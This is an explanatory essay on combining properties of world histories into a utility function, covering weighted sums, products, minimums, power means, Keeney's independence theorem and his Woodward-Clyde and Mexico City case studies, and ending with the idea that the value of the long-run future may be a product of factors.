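# Combining properties of world histories into a utility function: sums, products, minimums and diminishing returns

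## World histories, their properties and the ways to combine them

A utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome, with higher numbers for more preferred outcomes. In most textbook problems, an outcome is something small, such as a sum of money, a job offer or a basket of goods. An outcome can also be a world history, or history for short, which is everything that happens from some starting point onwards, whether it ends or goes on forever.

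There are far too many world histories to assign utilities to one by one. People who want a utility function over them instead choose a few high-level properties they care about, such as friendship, safety and cost, score histories on each property, and combine the scores into a single number. Adding the scores lets a surplus of friendship make up for a lack of safety, which taking the minimum would prevent. The method of combining scores also affects what a powerful optimiser will do with the function, how many questions about preferences someone has to answer before the function is complete, and whether any plan is best when histories never end.

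### Why histories, and why properties

A snapshot of the world at one date leaves out much of what people care about. For example, two towns might look the same in 2100, equally rich and peaceful, though only one went through a famine to get there. A utility function over histories can give the two towns different values, whereas one over states of the world in 2100 has to give them the same value.

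If a utility function can depend on full histories in any way, every behaviour maximises some utility function. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* gives the example of a creature that just twitches on the ground. The creature perfectly maximises a function that assigns 1 if it does whatever it in fact does in each situation, and 0 otherwise. So we can predict almost nothing from the claim that someone maximises a utility function over histories unless we restrict the function. A common restriction is that only a few properties of a history count.

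Defining those properties in physical terms is difficult. In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (2020), Demski describes a position he calls reductive utility, on which each possible world is a physical configuration of the universe and utility is a computable function of that configuration. If the universe consists of quarks and a person cares about beauty and consciousness, the function needs a "beauty-detector" and a "consciousness-detector" to find these things among the quarks, and nobody knows how to write either. The function would also need rewriting whenever physicists revised their list of basic particles, even if the person's values had stayed the same.

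Demski prefers to start from the agent, who infers both tables and quarks from experience, so neither belongs in the utility function more than the other. He also drops complete worlds and assigns utilities to events, which a person can describe without settling every other detail. But a utility function can use high-level concepts without giving up complete worlds. A history can be a complete course of events described in terms of people, towns and accidents, and physics then matters only for predicting which history will come about.

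Decision analysts call these properties attributes, and a list of them can count the same advantage more than once. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* compares two flats, one small and central at £800 a month, the other larger and suburban at £600. With scores for location, size and cost, the central flat gets 2 − 1 − 3 = −2 and the suburban flat −2 + 3 − 1 = 0. Adding rows for the commute and for how late the tenant can get up changes the totals to 0 and −2, so the central flat now scores higher even though neither flat has changed. The short commute and the later mornings are part of what makes a central location good, so the longer table counts the same advantage three times.

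A component utility is a function that scores a history on one property alone. It differs from how glad someone would be to learn that the history has that property. In the textbook's example, news of a 200 m² flat might be unwelcome because such a flat is probably too expensive or in the wrong place. The component utility of the size is still high, because it measures what the size contributes when location and cost stay fixed.

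A simple rule for combining properties reduces how many numbers a person must choose to define a utility function. Ten yes-or-no properties allow 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, and without a rule each would need its own number. If the component utilities add up, twenty numbers are enough, two for each property.

### What the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem supplies

The standard account of where utilities come from relies on lotteries. A lottery is an option whose outcome is uncertain, with a probability for each possible history. In 1947 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern considered a person whose preferences between lotteries meet four conditions:

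- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the person prefers one or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: someone who prefers L to M and M to N also prefers L to N.
- Continuity: if M lies between L and N in the person's preferences, some mixture of L and N is exactly as good as M.
- Independence: someone who prefers L to M still does so after mixing each of them, in the same proportion, with any third lottery.

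They proved that such a person acts as if maximising expected utility, the probability-weighted average of the possible histories' utilities. The proof also shows how to assign these utilities. The worst history gets 0 and the best gets 1. The utility of any history in between is the probability p at which the person is indifferent between having that history for certain and taking a lottery with chance p of the best history and 1 − p of the worst. The choice of zero and unit is arbitrary, but the preferences determine everything else about the function.

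The theorem does not specify how the utility function combines properties such as friendship and safety. It takes a complete set of preferences between lotteries and assigns one number to each history. A person can maximise the expected value of a sum, a product or a minimum of these properties and meet all four conditions. The fourth condition, called independence, concerns only the mixing of probabilities. It does not require someone's preferences about friendship to stay the same at every level of safety, which is a separate independence condition.

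The von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions also don't guarantee a sum when the parts of a history are its successive moments. Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error from numerical rewards, usually take the value of a history to be the sum of the rewards along the way. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) extends the conditions to sequential decisions. It shows that if preferences are also memoryless, each step contributes a reward and a factor that multiplies the value of everything still to come, and that a plain sum requires a stronger constraint on preferences.

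### The basic forms

Suppose a town faces three possible histories for the next century, and only friendship and safety matter. Each history has a level of friendship x₁ and a level of safety x₂, both on a scale from 0 to 1. History A scores (1.0, 0.1), so its inhabitants have the closest friendships imaginable but live in great danger. History B scores (0.5, 0.5) and history C scores (0.6, 0.3). No history beats another on both properties, so their ranking depends entirely on the form of the utility function.

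| Form | Formula | A | B | C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, equal weights | ½x₁ + ½x₂ | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.45 | A, B, C |
| Product | x₁ × x₂ | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.18 | B, C, A |
| Minimum | min(x₁, x₂) | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.30 | B, C, A |
| Maximum | max(x₁, x₂) | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.60 | A, C, B |
| Averaged square roots | ½√x₁ + ½√x₂ | 0.658 | 0.707 | 0.661 | B, C, A |

In the additive form, U = w₁u₁(x₁) + w₂u₂(x₂), where u₁ and u₂ are the component utilities and w₁ and w₂ are fixed weights. The first row of the table uses the simplest component utilities, the scores themselves. The scores then trade off at a constant rate. A gain of 0.1 in friendship makes up for a loss of 0.1 in safety, however dangerous the town already is, which is why A ranks first.

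The multiplicative form includes products of component utilities, so the value of one property depends on the level of the other. In a pure product of friendship and safety, raising friendship by 0.1 adds 0.01 to the total when safety is 0.1 and 0.05 when safety is 0.5. If either score is zero, the total is zero. Milder versions, such as U = k₁u₁ + k₂u₂ + k₃u₁u₂, give each property some value of its own and use the constant k₃ to set the interaction. A positive k₃ makes each property worth more when the other is high, a negative k₃ makes it worth less, and k₃ = 0 reduces the formula to a sum.

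In the minimum form, only the lowest component utility counts. More friendship doesn't raise the utility of A, because A's lowest component is safety. The maximum form counts only the highest component utility, and few people defend it. *Optimal Voting* (Armstrong and Mattei, 2026) applies these forms to voters' utilities and includes the maximum mainly for completeness, remarking that it largely represents unfairness.

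Diminishing returns are a feature of the component utilities, so they can occur within a sum. A component utility has diminishing returns when it is concave, meaning that each further unit of the property adds less than the one before. With square roots, a rise in safety from 0.1 to 0.2 adds 0.13 to the component utility, while a rise from 0.9 to 1.0 adds 0.05. Using square roots moves A from first place to last, though by a margin of only 0.003.

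In *Balancing Act* (2024), a language model writes candidate reward functions to satisfy requests that have several clauses. Each candidate gets a score on every clause, and the user selects the one whose scores have the highest sum, product or minimum. Using the sum allows a candidate that serves one clause well and another badly, using the minimum protects every clause from neglect, and using the product falls in between.

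### One family that contains them

Apart from small adjustments to the product and to the averaged square roots, neither of which changes the order of the histories, all the forms in the table belong to a single family with an adjustable exponent r:

M(r) = (w₁x₁^r + w₂x₂^r)^(1/r)

The scores must be positive and the weights must add up to 1. Mathematicians call this the weighted power mean. Pardeshi, Procaccia and colleagues use it to combine the utilities of different people in *Learning Social Welfare Functions* (2024). They note that with equal weights it yields the "constant elasticity of substitution" functions that economists have long studied. The special cases are as follows.

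- At r = 1 the exponents disappear and the weighted sum remains.
- Near r = 0, x^r is approximately 1 + r log x. Because the weights add up to 1, the bracket is approximately 1 + r(w₁ log x₁ + w₂ log x₂), and raising it to the power 1/r gives, in the limit, x₁^w₁ × x₂^w₂. This is a weighted product. With equal weights it is the square root of the plain product, so the order is the same.
- As r goes to minus infinity, the smallest score has by far the largest r-th power and swamps the others. The outer exponent 1/r turns that power back into the score itself, and the weight in front of it tends to 1. The minimum is left.
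- As r goes to plus infinity, the largest score dominates in the same way, and the maximum is left.

At r = ½ the family gives the square of the averaged square roots, which again leaves the order unchanged. A large negative r gives a soft minimum, a smooth function that stays close to the lowest score. At r = −10, the values of A, B and C are 0.107, 0.5 and 0.32, compared with true minimums of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.3.

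The value of a history never falls as r rises, and it lies between the history's lowest and highest scores. B, with two equal scores, is worth 0.5 at every r. A, the most lopsided history, rises from 0.1 to 1.0, which causes most of the changes in the order. Up to about r = 0.52, the order is B, C, A. Then A overtakes C, and at about 0.78 it overtakes B as well. The order A, B, C lasts until about 3.26, where C passes B. The square root has an exponent of 0.5, just below the first of these changes, so it ranks C only narrowly above A. Someone who chose an exponent of 0.6, which reflects nearly the same view of diminishing returns, would rank A second.

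The exponent r also determines how much a gain in one property is worth relative to a gain in another. With equal weights, a small gain in safety is worth (x₁/x₂)^(1−r) times an equal gain in friendship. In history A, friendship is ten times as high as safety, so the gain in safety is worth the same as the gain in friendship at r = 1, about 3 times as much at r = ½, 10 times as much near r = 0, and 100 times as much at r = −1.

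One argument for using this family, beyond convenience, comes from axioms. *Algorithms and Analysis for Optimizing Robust Objectives in Fair Machine Learning* (2024) draws on work by Cousins, who proposed a set of axioms for combining people's utilities and proved that the weighted power means are the only functions that satisfy them. Exponents below 1 are also attractive in that setting because maximising the function then rewards a more equal distribution. But both arguments concern people. It is plausible that one person's welfare should count like another's, and much less obvious that friendship and safety deserve equal treatment, or that balance makes a history better. The family still provides a useful range of options for combining properties of histories, but the choice of r needs its own justification.

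### Ranking certain outcomes and ranking lotteries

The orders in the table concern histories that someone could have for certain. For that purpose only the order of the numbers matters, so squaring them all or taking their logarithms changes nothing. Utilities of this kind are ordinal. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* includes an exercise on whether the preferences of a person who cares only about wealth w and height h, and whose utility is w × h, have an additive representation. They do if w and h are positive, because log w + log h ranks every combination as the product does.

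The product and the sum of logarithms can rank lotteries differently. Suppose a person can have either C for certain or a lottery that gives B with probability 0.6 and A with probability 0.4. The lottery's expected product is 0.6 × 0.25 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.19, which is more than C's 0.18, so a person who maximises the expected product takes the lottery. The lottery's expected sum of logarithms is 0.6 × log 0.25 + 0.4 × log 0.10, or about −1.75 in natural logarithms. This is less than C's log 0.18, about −1.71, so a person who maximises the expected sum of logarithms takes C.

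Both people rank B first, C second and A last, but they differ in how much risk of A they will accept. With A at 0 and B at 1, the von Neumann–Morgenstern recipe gives C a utility of about 0.53 for the first person and about 0.64 for the second. Only questions about gambles can reveal this difference, because the two people rank the guaranteed outcomes identically.

A claim that preferences "are additive" is incomplete unless it specifies whether lotteries are included. When outcomes are certain, Armstrong and Mattei use a transform, (t^r − 1)/r for r other than zero and log t at r = 0, that turns any power mean with a finite exponent into an average of separate terms, one for each voter. This does not work for the minimum and the maximum, because a single score determines each of them. For expected values, the outer exponent 1/r prevents the expected power mean from being split into separate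 terms, except at r = 1, and at r = 0 after taking logarithms. For other finite exponents, Armstrong and Mattei use an approximation that becomes accurate as the number of voters grows, so it is of little help to someone with two or three properties.

### What a weight means

Learning the weights of a power mean takes more evidence than learning its exponent. Pardeshi and colleagues worked out how many comparisons between pairs of options are enough to learn a power mean from a decision-maker's choices. That number grows only with the logarithm of the number of scores to combine if the weights are known, but slightly faster than the number of scores if they are unknown.

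A judgment such as "safety matters as much as friendship" does not determine the weights until the range of each property is stated, though people often take the shortcut of asking directly how important each property is. Suppose that the safety scale in the example measures accidental deaths per 100,000 inhabitants a year, with 100 deaths scored 0 and no deaths scored 1. History A has 90 deaths, B has 50 and C has 70. An analyst who considers only these three histories might well score 90 deaths as 0 and 50 as 1, which changes the safety scores of A, B and C to 0, 1 and 0.5. If the friendship scores and the equal weights stay the same, the weighted sums become 0.50, 0.75 and 0.55, and the order changes from A, B, C to B, C, A.

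The analyst has changed the preferences without noticing. Half of the total weight used to cover a range of 100 deaths and now covers a range of 40, so each death avoided counts two and a half times as much. To keep the original preferences, the analyst has to reduce the weight of safety in proportion to its range, so that its ratio to the weight of friendship falls from 1:1 to 2:5. The weights are then about 0.29 for safety and 0.71 for friendship, which restores the order A, B, C. A weight measures how much it is worth to move a property from the bottom of its stated range to the top, relative to the same move on the other properties.

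People don't make this correction reliably. In the experiments of *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models*, subjects who gave importance weights directly did not adjust them to the range at all. *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements* tested two methods and found that subjects adjusted their judgments with both, but by less than the theory requires. The shortfall was smaller when the experimenters inferred the weights by regression than when they asked subjects for ratios of importance.

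Normalisation, the step of putting component utilities on a common scale before combining them, also affects products and minimums, but in a different way. Changing the unit of measurement doesn't change the ranking by product, since doubling every safety score doubles every total, but moving the zero can. If the safety scale is stretched so that 0 stands for 200 deaths instead of 100, the safety scores of A, B and C become 0.55, 0.75 and 0.65. The products become 0.55, 0.375 and 0.39, so A moves from last place to first. The ranking by minimum also changes, from B, C, A to C, A, B, because the lower of two scores depends on both the zero and the unit of each scale.

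## A consulting firm's goals: when preferences require a sum or a product

In 1972 a committee at Woodward-Clyde Consultants, a group of engineering firms, wrote down twelve goals for the company, gave each a weight and added up the scores. A vice-president of one of the firms later answered a long series of questions about trade-offs and gambles, and no weighted sum could match his answers. By 1974 the company had replaced the sum with a multiplicative utility function over ten goals.

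### Twelve goals and a weighted sum

*Examining Corporate Policy Using Multiattribute Utility Analysis* (Keeney, 1975) describes the company, which Keeney advised as a consultant. Its firms worked on earth dams, nuclear power stations and pipelines, and earned about $25 million in fees in 1973. Every shareholder was a senior professional on the staff, so the owners cared about their working lives as well as their dividends. The company's official purpose was to help employees realise their "personal, professional, and financial goals".

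The committee split this purpose into financial growth and growth in professional capabilities, with a weight of 0.5 each, and kept splitting until it had twelve attributes it could measure. An attribute's weight was the product of the fractions assigned at each split leading to it. Staff proficiency received half of the professional side, and relevant experience received half of proficiency, so relevant experience had a weight of 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125. The range of services offered had the largest weight, 0.15. Retained earnings, the profit kept in the business, had a weight of 0.12.

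For each attribute, the committee drew a component function from 0 to 1 and marked the present level and the highest level it thought achievable. The attribute's weight times the gap between these levels was its "deficiency". Suppose retained earnings, which had a weight of 0.12, stood at 0.4 and could reach 0.9. The deficiency would be 0.12 × 0.5 = 0.06. A gap of 0.6 in formal training, which had a weight of 0.075, would give a deficiency of 0.045, so the company would work on retained earnings first.

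Keeney found four faults in this scheme:

- The committee had chosen the weights without explicitly considering the range of each attribute. Retained earnings ran from 0 to 8% of fees and geographic coverage of the United States from 25% to 100%, and a weight means little until someone states such a range.
- It had estimated each component function by direct judgment, separately from the others.
- The total was a value function, which ranks outcomes that are certain. The company wanted to compare policies whose results were uncertain, and the expected value of such a function is not a guide to those.
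- A sum gave the committee no way to examine overlap between goals. In a sum, a gain on one goal adds the same amount whatever the levels of the others, even if two goals partly serve the same purpose.

The committee and the board still thought the sum was a big improvement on unquantified goals, and the later work started from it.

Keeney carried out that work with Keshavan Nair, the vice-president whose preferences they measured first. They began by asking whether each goal had a better measure. For formal training, the measure was the average number of degrees per professional, counting a bachelor's degree as 1, a master's as 2 and a doctorate as 3. The 1972 component function rose to a peak at 2.25 and then fell. A table of possible staff mixes showed that if a quarter of the staff had only a bachelor's degree, at least half would need doctorates to reach that peak. Nair lowered the peak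 to 2.1, which requires 35% of the staff to have doctorates if the same quarter have only a bachelor's degree.

### Three kinds of independence

The von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions don't determine the form of the utility function, so evidence for a sum or a product must come from other facts about the person's preferences. Decision analysts look for these facts by asking questions about independence. *Multiattribute Utility Analysis* (Keeney, 1975) defines preferential independence and utility independence. Additive independence is a stronger condition.

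**Preferential independence.** A pair of properties is preferentially independent of the rest if the person's preferences between combinations of the two don't depend on the fixed levels of the rest. For example, an analyst could ask Nair to suppose that growth in the retirement plan is at its lowest level, and ask how high retained earnings would have to be to make this as good as having the best retirement plan and no retained earnings. The analyst then changes the levels of the other eight goals and asks again. If the pair is preferentially independent of those goals, Nair's answer stays the same.

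**Utility independence.** A property is utility independent of the rest if the person's preferences between lotteries over that property alone do not depend on the fixed levels of the rest. To test this for retained earnings, we can ask the person what certain level would be as good as an even chance of 0% or 8%. The answer must be the same whether the other goals are at their worst or best levels.

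**Additive independence** holds when preferences between lotteries depend only on the probabilities of each property's levels taken separately, not on how the properties occur together. For two properties, the analyst offers a choice between a lottery with an even chance of (best, best) or (worst, worst) and one with an even chance of (best, worst) or (worst, best). Each property has a 50% chance of its best level in both lotteries, so a person whose preferences satisfy the condition is indifferent.

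If a set of properties is utility independent of the rest, it is also preferentially independent of them. Keeney (1976) explains in *Utility Independence Properties on Overlapping Attributes* that a guaranteed outcome is a lottery with no uncertainty, so a condition on all lotteries also covers guaranteed outcomes. The converse is not always true, because someone may keep the same trade-offs at every level of the other properties but take more risks when those levels are high.

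### The pay example

Keeney and Nair went through the twelve goals in pairs and found preferential independence in most cases. The exceptions changed the list.

The clearest failure involved pay. It had seemed useful to replace the single goal of base pay with three, for senior principals, for junior principals and associates, and for candidates hoping to become associates. But the amount of retained earnings that seemed worth giving up for a rise for the candidates depended on what the other two groups received. If those groups got large rises, it seemed reasonable to give up more to bring the candidates to a comparable level than if they got small ones, because the members cared about fairness between the groups. The pair "candidates' pay and retained earnings" was therefore not independent of the other goals.

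Keeney and Nair could have solved this problem by measuring an additive value function over the three pay levels. Such a function existed because, with all the other goals fixed, each pair of pay levels was independent of the third. Instead, they went back to a single measure of base pay, because it was simpler and they thought the committee members could keep fairness in mind when they judged it. This restored the independence condition but took fairness out of the formula. Two pay plans with the same average rise now receive the same score, unless the person who enters the score remembers to adjust it.

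A second problem was that "ability to attract shareholders' investment" duplicated other goals. Retained earnings already captured how desirable it was to invest in the company, and base and incentive pay captured whether staff could afford to, so Keeney and Nair dropped it. Abbas (2010) suggests a test for such cases in the tutorial *Constructing Multiattribute Utility Functions for Decision Analysis*. If a buyer is indifferent between two houses with the same total cost but different maintenance costs, the buyer cares about maintenance costs only as part of the total and should not score them separately.

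Base pay and incentive pay also overlapped, since both reward work, so incentive pay together with retained earnings was not exactly independent of the other goals. The two men judged the overlap small because base pay was for competent work within normal duties and incentive pay was for effort beyond them. After considerable checking, they treated independence as a reasonable approximation. They also merged two measures of the retirement plan into one, which left ten goals. Nair accepted that every pair of these was preferentially independent of the other eight within the stated ranges, and the rest of the 1974 committee agreed provisionally.

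### Keeney's theorem

Keeney (1974), in *Multiplicative Utility Functions*, proved that a small set of such conditions is enough to determine the form. Take three or more properties and pick any one of them. Suppose that this property is utility independent of the rest, and that each pair made up of this property and one other is preferentially independent of the rest. Then the utility function is either the sum

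U = k₁u₁ + k₂u₂ + … + kₙuₙ

or the product

1 + KU = (1 + Kk₁u₁)(1 + Kk₂u₂) … (1 + Kkₙuₙ).

The component utilities and U all run from 0 to 1. Each constant kᵢ lies between 0 and 1 and equals the utility of a history with property i at its best and everything else at its worst. The constant K is greater than −1 and not zero.

The number of conditions equals the number of properties. With ten goals there are nine pairs to check and one condition on lotteries, and no question asks the person to trade off more than two goals or to consider gambles on more than one. K requires no question of its own. When every property is at its best, all the utilities equal 1 and the formula becomes

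1 + K = (1 + Kk₁)(1 + Kk₂) … (1 + Kkₙ),

which determines K once the kᵢ are known. If the kᵢ add up to exactly 1, the sum is the right form. If they add up to less than 1, K is positive, and if they add up to more than 1, K lies between −1 and 0.

For two properties, the requirement is that each is utility independent of the other. To begin the proof, set the utility to 0 when both properties are at their worst. Let a(x₁) be the utility when the first property is at level x₁ and the second is at its worst, and let b(x₂) be the utility when the second is at level x₂ and the first is at its worst.

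1. The person's preferences between lotteries over the first property are the same at every level of the second. Preferences between lotteries determine a utility function except for its zero and its unit. So at any fixed x₂, the utility of the first property must be a(x₁) with a different zero and unit: U = f(x₂) + g(x₂)a(x₁).
2. When the first property is at its worst, a(x₁) = 0 and U = b(x₂), so f is the same function as b. This gives U = b(x₂) + g(x₂)a(x₁).
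3. The same argument with the properties exchanged gives U = a(x₁) + h(x₁)b(x₂).
4. Setting the two expressions equal and rearranging, wherever a and b are not zero, gives (g(x₂) − 1)/b(x₂) = (h(x₁) − 1)/a(x₁).
5. The left side can change only with x₂ and the right side only with x₁, yet they are equal for every combination. Both must therefore be a constant, K.
6. So g(x₂) = 1 + Kb(x₂), and U = a + b + Kab. Multiplying by K and adding 1 gives 1 + KU = (1 + Ka)(1 + Kb).

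Writing a as k₁u₁ and b as k₂u₂ gives Keeney's formula, which reduces to the sum when K = 0. Keeney proves more general results about overlapping groups of properties using the same step, in which a function of one property equals a function of another.

The two conditions leave one number to describe how the properties interact, and they exclude many functions that look reasonable, including the minimum. Suppose a town's utility is the lower of its friendship and safety scores. With safety at 1, an even chance of a friendship score of 0 or 1 is as good as a certain score of 0.5. With safety at 0.3, friendship above 0.3 adds nothing, so the same gamble is only as good as a certain score of 0.15. The person's attitude to gambles on friendship therefore depends on safety, which violates utility independence.

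### Complements and substitutes

With two properties, solving the equation for K gives K = (1 − k₁ − k₂)/(k₁k₂). The table again uses friendship and safety, with k₁ = k₂.

| k₁ = k₂ | K | Gain from best friendship, safety at worst | Gain from best friendship, safety at best | Even chance of (best, best) or (worst, worst) | Even chance of (best, worst) or (worst, best) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4.44 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
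| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.7 | −0.82 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 |

In the first row the properties are complements. Friendship is worth more than twice as much in a safe town as in a dangerous one, so someone with these preferences would rather take the lottery that gives both or neither. In the last row the properties are substitutes. Either one provides most of the available value, so this person prefers the lottery that guarantees exactly one. Only the person in the middle row is indifferent between the two lotteries, as additive independence requires.

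Choices between outcomes that are certain cannot reveal this difference. As with the plain product, taking logarithms turns the multiplicative formula into a sum that ranks these outcomes in the same order (with the sign reversed if K is negative). All three people in the table therefore have additive value functions.

At Woodward-Clyde, too, the preferential independence that Nair accepted implies that some additive value function correctly ranks outcomes that are certain. The 1972 committee could therefore have had a valid sum for that purpose, but it was mistaken if it also expected the sum to guide choices under uncertainty.

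### The company's final function

To apply the theorem, Keeney needed at least one goal that was utility independent of the other nine. Retained earnings met this condition, and as a consistency check he confirmed that some other goals did too.

Keeney then measured the ten component utilities with gambles. Nair considered retained earnings of 2% of fees as good as an even chance of 0% or 8%, so 2% received a utility of 0.5. That gamble averages 4%, so Nair was strongly averse to risk. He considered 0.75% as good as an even chance of 0% or 2%, and 4% as good as an even chance of 2% or 8%, which gave these levels utilities of 0.25 and 0.75. As a check, Keeney asked him to compare 4% for certain with a 0.75 chance of 8% and a 0.25 chance of nothing. Nair was indifferent, which was consistent with his earlier answers.

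To find the relative sizes of the constants, Nair next imagined all ten goals at their worst and said which one he would most like to raise to its best. His first choice was retained earnings, followed by formal training. He then stated an exact trade-off for nine pairs of goals. For example, retained earnings of 3% with the retirement plan at its lowest level were as good to him as no retained earnings with the best retirement plan. Since 3% has a component utility of 0.66, the constant for the retirement plan had to be 0.66 times the constant for retained earnings.

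These comparisons give only the ratios between the constants. To find their sizes, Keeney asked Nair to choose between a guaranteed outcome and a lottery. The guaranteed outcome had the best level of retained earnings and the worst level of the other nine goals. The lottery gave the best level of all ten goals with probability p, and otherwise the worst level of all ten. Nair was indifferent at p = 0.67, so the constant for retained earnings was 0.67. The constant for the retirement plan was then about 0.44, and all ten constants added up to 4.505.

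The utility function is a sum only if the total is . With the same ratios, that would have required Nair to be indifferent at a probability of about 0.15 instead of 0.67. Keeney calls this question difficult, and a person's answer might easily be off by 0.1 or 0.2, but correcting an error of that size would not make the function additive.

Ten constants with this total and a largest value of 0.67 put K between −1 and about −0.998. When K is so close to −1, the formula is almost the same as

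1 − U = (1 − k₁u₁)(1 − k₂u₂) … (1 − k₁₀u₁₀),

so every goal that the company achieves removes a fraction of the remaining shortfall. The best retained earnings alone yield 0.67. Adding the best retirement plan raises the utility to about 0.82, whereas a sum with the same constants would give 1.11, more than the utility of achieving everything. If all ten goals are halfway up their utility scales, the total is already at least 0.92.

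Keeney describes this as a high level of complementarity, but the reason he gives fits goals that are substitutes. The committee felt that if retained earnings were high, the company could take care of the other goals with the right policies. Money saved this year can pay for training or salaries next year, so a bad result on those goals matters less.

These preferences depend on how long a bad result lasts. Nair first chose a probability of 0.75 for results over a single year, then 0.67 when the levels were averages over three years. The members thought the company could stand one bad year on most goals and make up for it the next year, but they found it much less attractive to wait five years before spending its high earnings on neglected goals. The form of a utility function over histories therefore depends partly on the period over which each property is averaged, since two properties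 may be close substitutes within one year but much weaker substitutes over a decade.

Nair then repeated the procedure with the other members of the 1974 committee, and they could all accept a slightly changed version of his own function. They used it to find disagreements and explain their views to one another, and did not intend the board to follow it blindly. One participant said that such trade-offs had always been "somewhat fuzzy" until then. When the company reorganised in late 1974, many directors judged the plan by asking whether it would improve performance on the listed goals. They needed the list for this but hardly needed the formula, and Keeney reports no comparison between decisions made with and without the function.

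### Values without limits

All of Woodward-Clyde's goals had a best and a worst level. Someone who assigns utilities to world histories may believe there are no such limits, because a history could always contain more happiness or more suffering. Fishburn and Keeney (1975) examined this case in *Generalized Utility Independence and Some Implications* for the additive form, the multiplicative form and a "quasi-additive" form, which has more constants for the interactions. They showed that if utility has no upper or lower bound, either the additive form holds or the person's preferences over some properties reverse.

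The two-property formula shows why. There is no worst history to use as the zero, so let some ordinary history have utility 0, and let a and b measure gains and losses from there. In U = a + b + Kab, an increase of 1 in a changes the total by 1 + Kb. Preferences over the first property therefore keep their direction only while 1 + Kb is positive, and preferences over the second only while 1 + Ka is positive. If both factors are always positive, so is their product, 1 + KU. U then stays above −1/K if K is positive and below −1/K if K is negative, so it is bounded on one side. A utility function that is unbounded both above and below must have K = 0 or allow preferences over one property to reverse depending on the level of the other.

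With K = 4.44, the reversal occurs when b falls below −0.225. If b measures safety and a measures friendship, closer friendships make the history worse once the town is dangerous enough. Few people would accept this about friendship, but some reversals are intended. For example, if the value of a history is the number of people times their average wellbeing, adding a person at the average level is good when the average is positive and bad when it is negative.

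A person who accepts the independence conditions and believes that good and bad are both unlimited therefore has to add the quantities or say which preferences should reverse. Limiting either the good or the bad makes other forms possible. For example, a product of quantities that never fall below zero can grow forever without reversing any preferences, because its lowest value is zero.

### Mexico City's airports

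Keeney applied the same method to a public decision with more at stake. In 1971 Mexico's Ministry of Public Works had to recommend to the president how to develop the capital's airports for the rest of the century, mainly which sites should handle domestic, international, military and other flights. Keeney (1973), in *A Decision Analysis with Multiple Objectives*, evaluated the strategies on six attributes: cost, capacity, safety, noise, access time and social disruption. He and his colleagues assessed probabilities for each strategy's effects and measured the utility function of the director of airports. Keeney used the study to illustrate the theorem, under which six component utilities and six constants are enough to specify that function.

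The six attributes left out much of what a president has to consider. The analysts built a second model that included political effects, prestige and the flexibility to change the plan later. According to Keeney, the work strongly influenced the ministry's recommendations, though it is unclear how much it affected the final decision.

### When people's answers do not fit

A person's preferences may not meet these conditions. Abbas gives the example of a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. Its value depends on the thickness of each layer and also on the ratio of peanut butter to jelly, so the amount of peanut butter that someone wants changes with the amount of jelly. Adding peanut butter can therefore make the sandwich better or worse, depending on how much jelly it has. Neither of Keeney's two forms can represent that if the attributes are the thicknesses of the layers. The properties of a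 history may well interact in the same way. For example, more freedom to move between towns could be good when the towns are stable and harmful when they are close to collapse.

People's answers may also be unreliable evidence of their preferences. *Preferences for Proxy Attributes* reports an experiment in which subjects traded off the cost of pollution control against the level of emissions, an indirect measure of illness. Almost all of them gave emissions more weight than expected utility theory prescribes, and in a simulated policy decision this error caused a substantial loss. Their answers best fit the idea that people set the constants by a general feeling of how important each objective is. Several of Woodward-Clyde's attributes were also indirect measures. For example, the share of fees spent on professional development matters mainly because of what the staff learn. Nair's trade-offs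 could contain the same bias even if his answers were perfectly consistent with one another.

Keeney defended the two forms as approximations. He had already discussed how to use them when the conditions fail in *Utility Independence and Preferences for Multiattributed Consequences* (1971). In his 1975 survey, he argued that they are the practical choice with four or more attributes, because other forms require many more answers. If the conditions hold only roughly, the function may still be close enough. If they fail badly in one region, an analyst can use separate functions for separate regions or a more general form. He also pointed out that the usual alternative is weak, since a team may spend years modelling the consequences before a decision-maker weighs them up informally in about a week.

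The survey includes some evidence that people can answer the questions. For his doctorate, Keeney measured the preferences of a nurse who ordered blood for a hospital and had to balance shortages against blood that went out of date. She had no scientific training, but her answers satisfied utility independence and the function seemed to represent her preferences reasonably well. In an earlier study, Yntema and Klem built functions for twenty air force pilots who judged how safe it was to land in various conditions. They used a more general form than Keeney's, with eight constants for three attributes. They compared its rankings with each pilot's choices in forty pairs of situations and considered the results satisfactory. But the outcomes in these choices were certain, so the comparison could not show whether the function represented the pilots' attitudes to risk. Another approach is to learn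 the form from a large record of past judgments, as researchers have done with peer reviewers' ratings.

The defence is strongest when the ranges are narrow. Keeney and Nair first planned to measure preferences for formal training on a scale from 1 to 3 degrees per person. They then realised that the company could not exist in roughly its present form near either end, and limited the scale to between 1.5 and 2.5. Nair accepted the independence conditions only within such limits. Someone who scores whole histories often can't narrow the ranges in this way, because the function has to rank the extreme outcomes too. A form that is nearly right for the middle of the range can then be badly wrong about the histories that matter most.

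## The value of the long-run future as a product of factors

At Woodward-Clyde, high retained earnings could make up for weak results on most other goals. In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) argue that the value of humanity's long-run future may instead behave like a product of many factors, so that one serious flaw loses most of the value however well everything else goes. Forethought, a research organisation, published the essay in a series on how to improve the futures in which humanity survives.

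### A utopia with one flaw

The essay describes a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people live at a time, all of them very happy and free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. War has ended, nature has recovered and animals hardly suffer. Moorhouse and MacAskill think that even this future could fall far short of the best humanity could achieve. It might be tiny compared with a civilisation spread over many galaxies. Its citizens might own digital minds that deserve rights. They might also build machines that feel only bliss, which would be a terrible waste if knowledge and friendship matter too. Most of these questions have no answer that is safe on every reasonable moral view, and the inhabitants might never notice their mistake.

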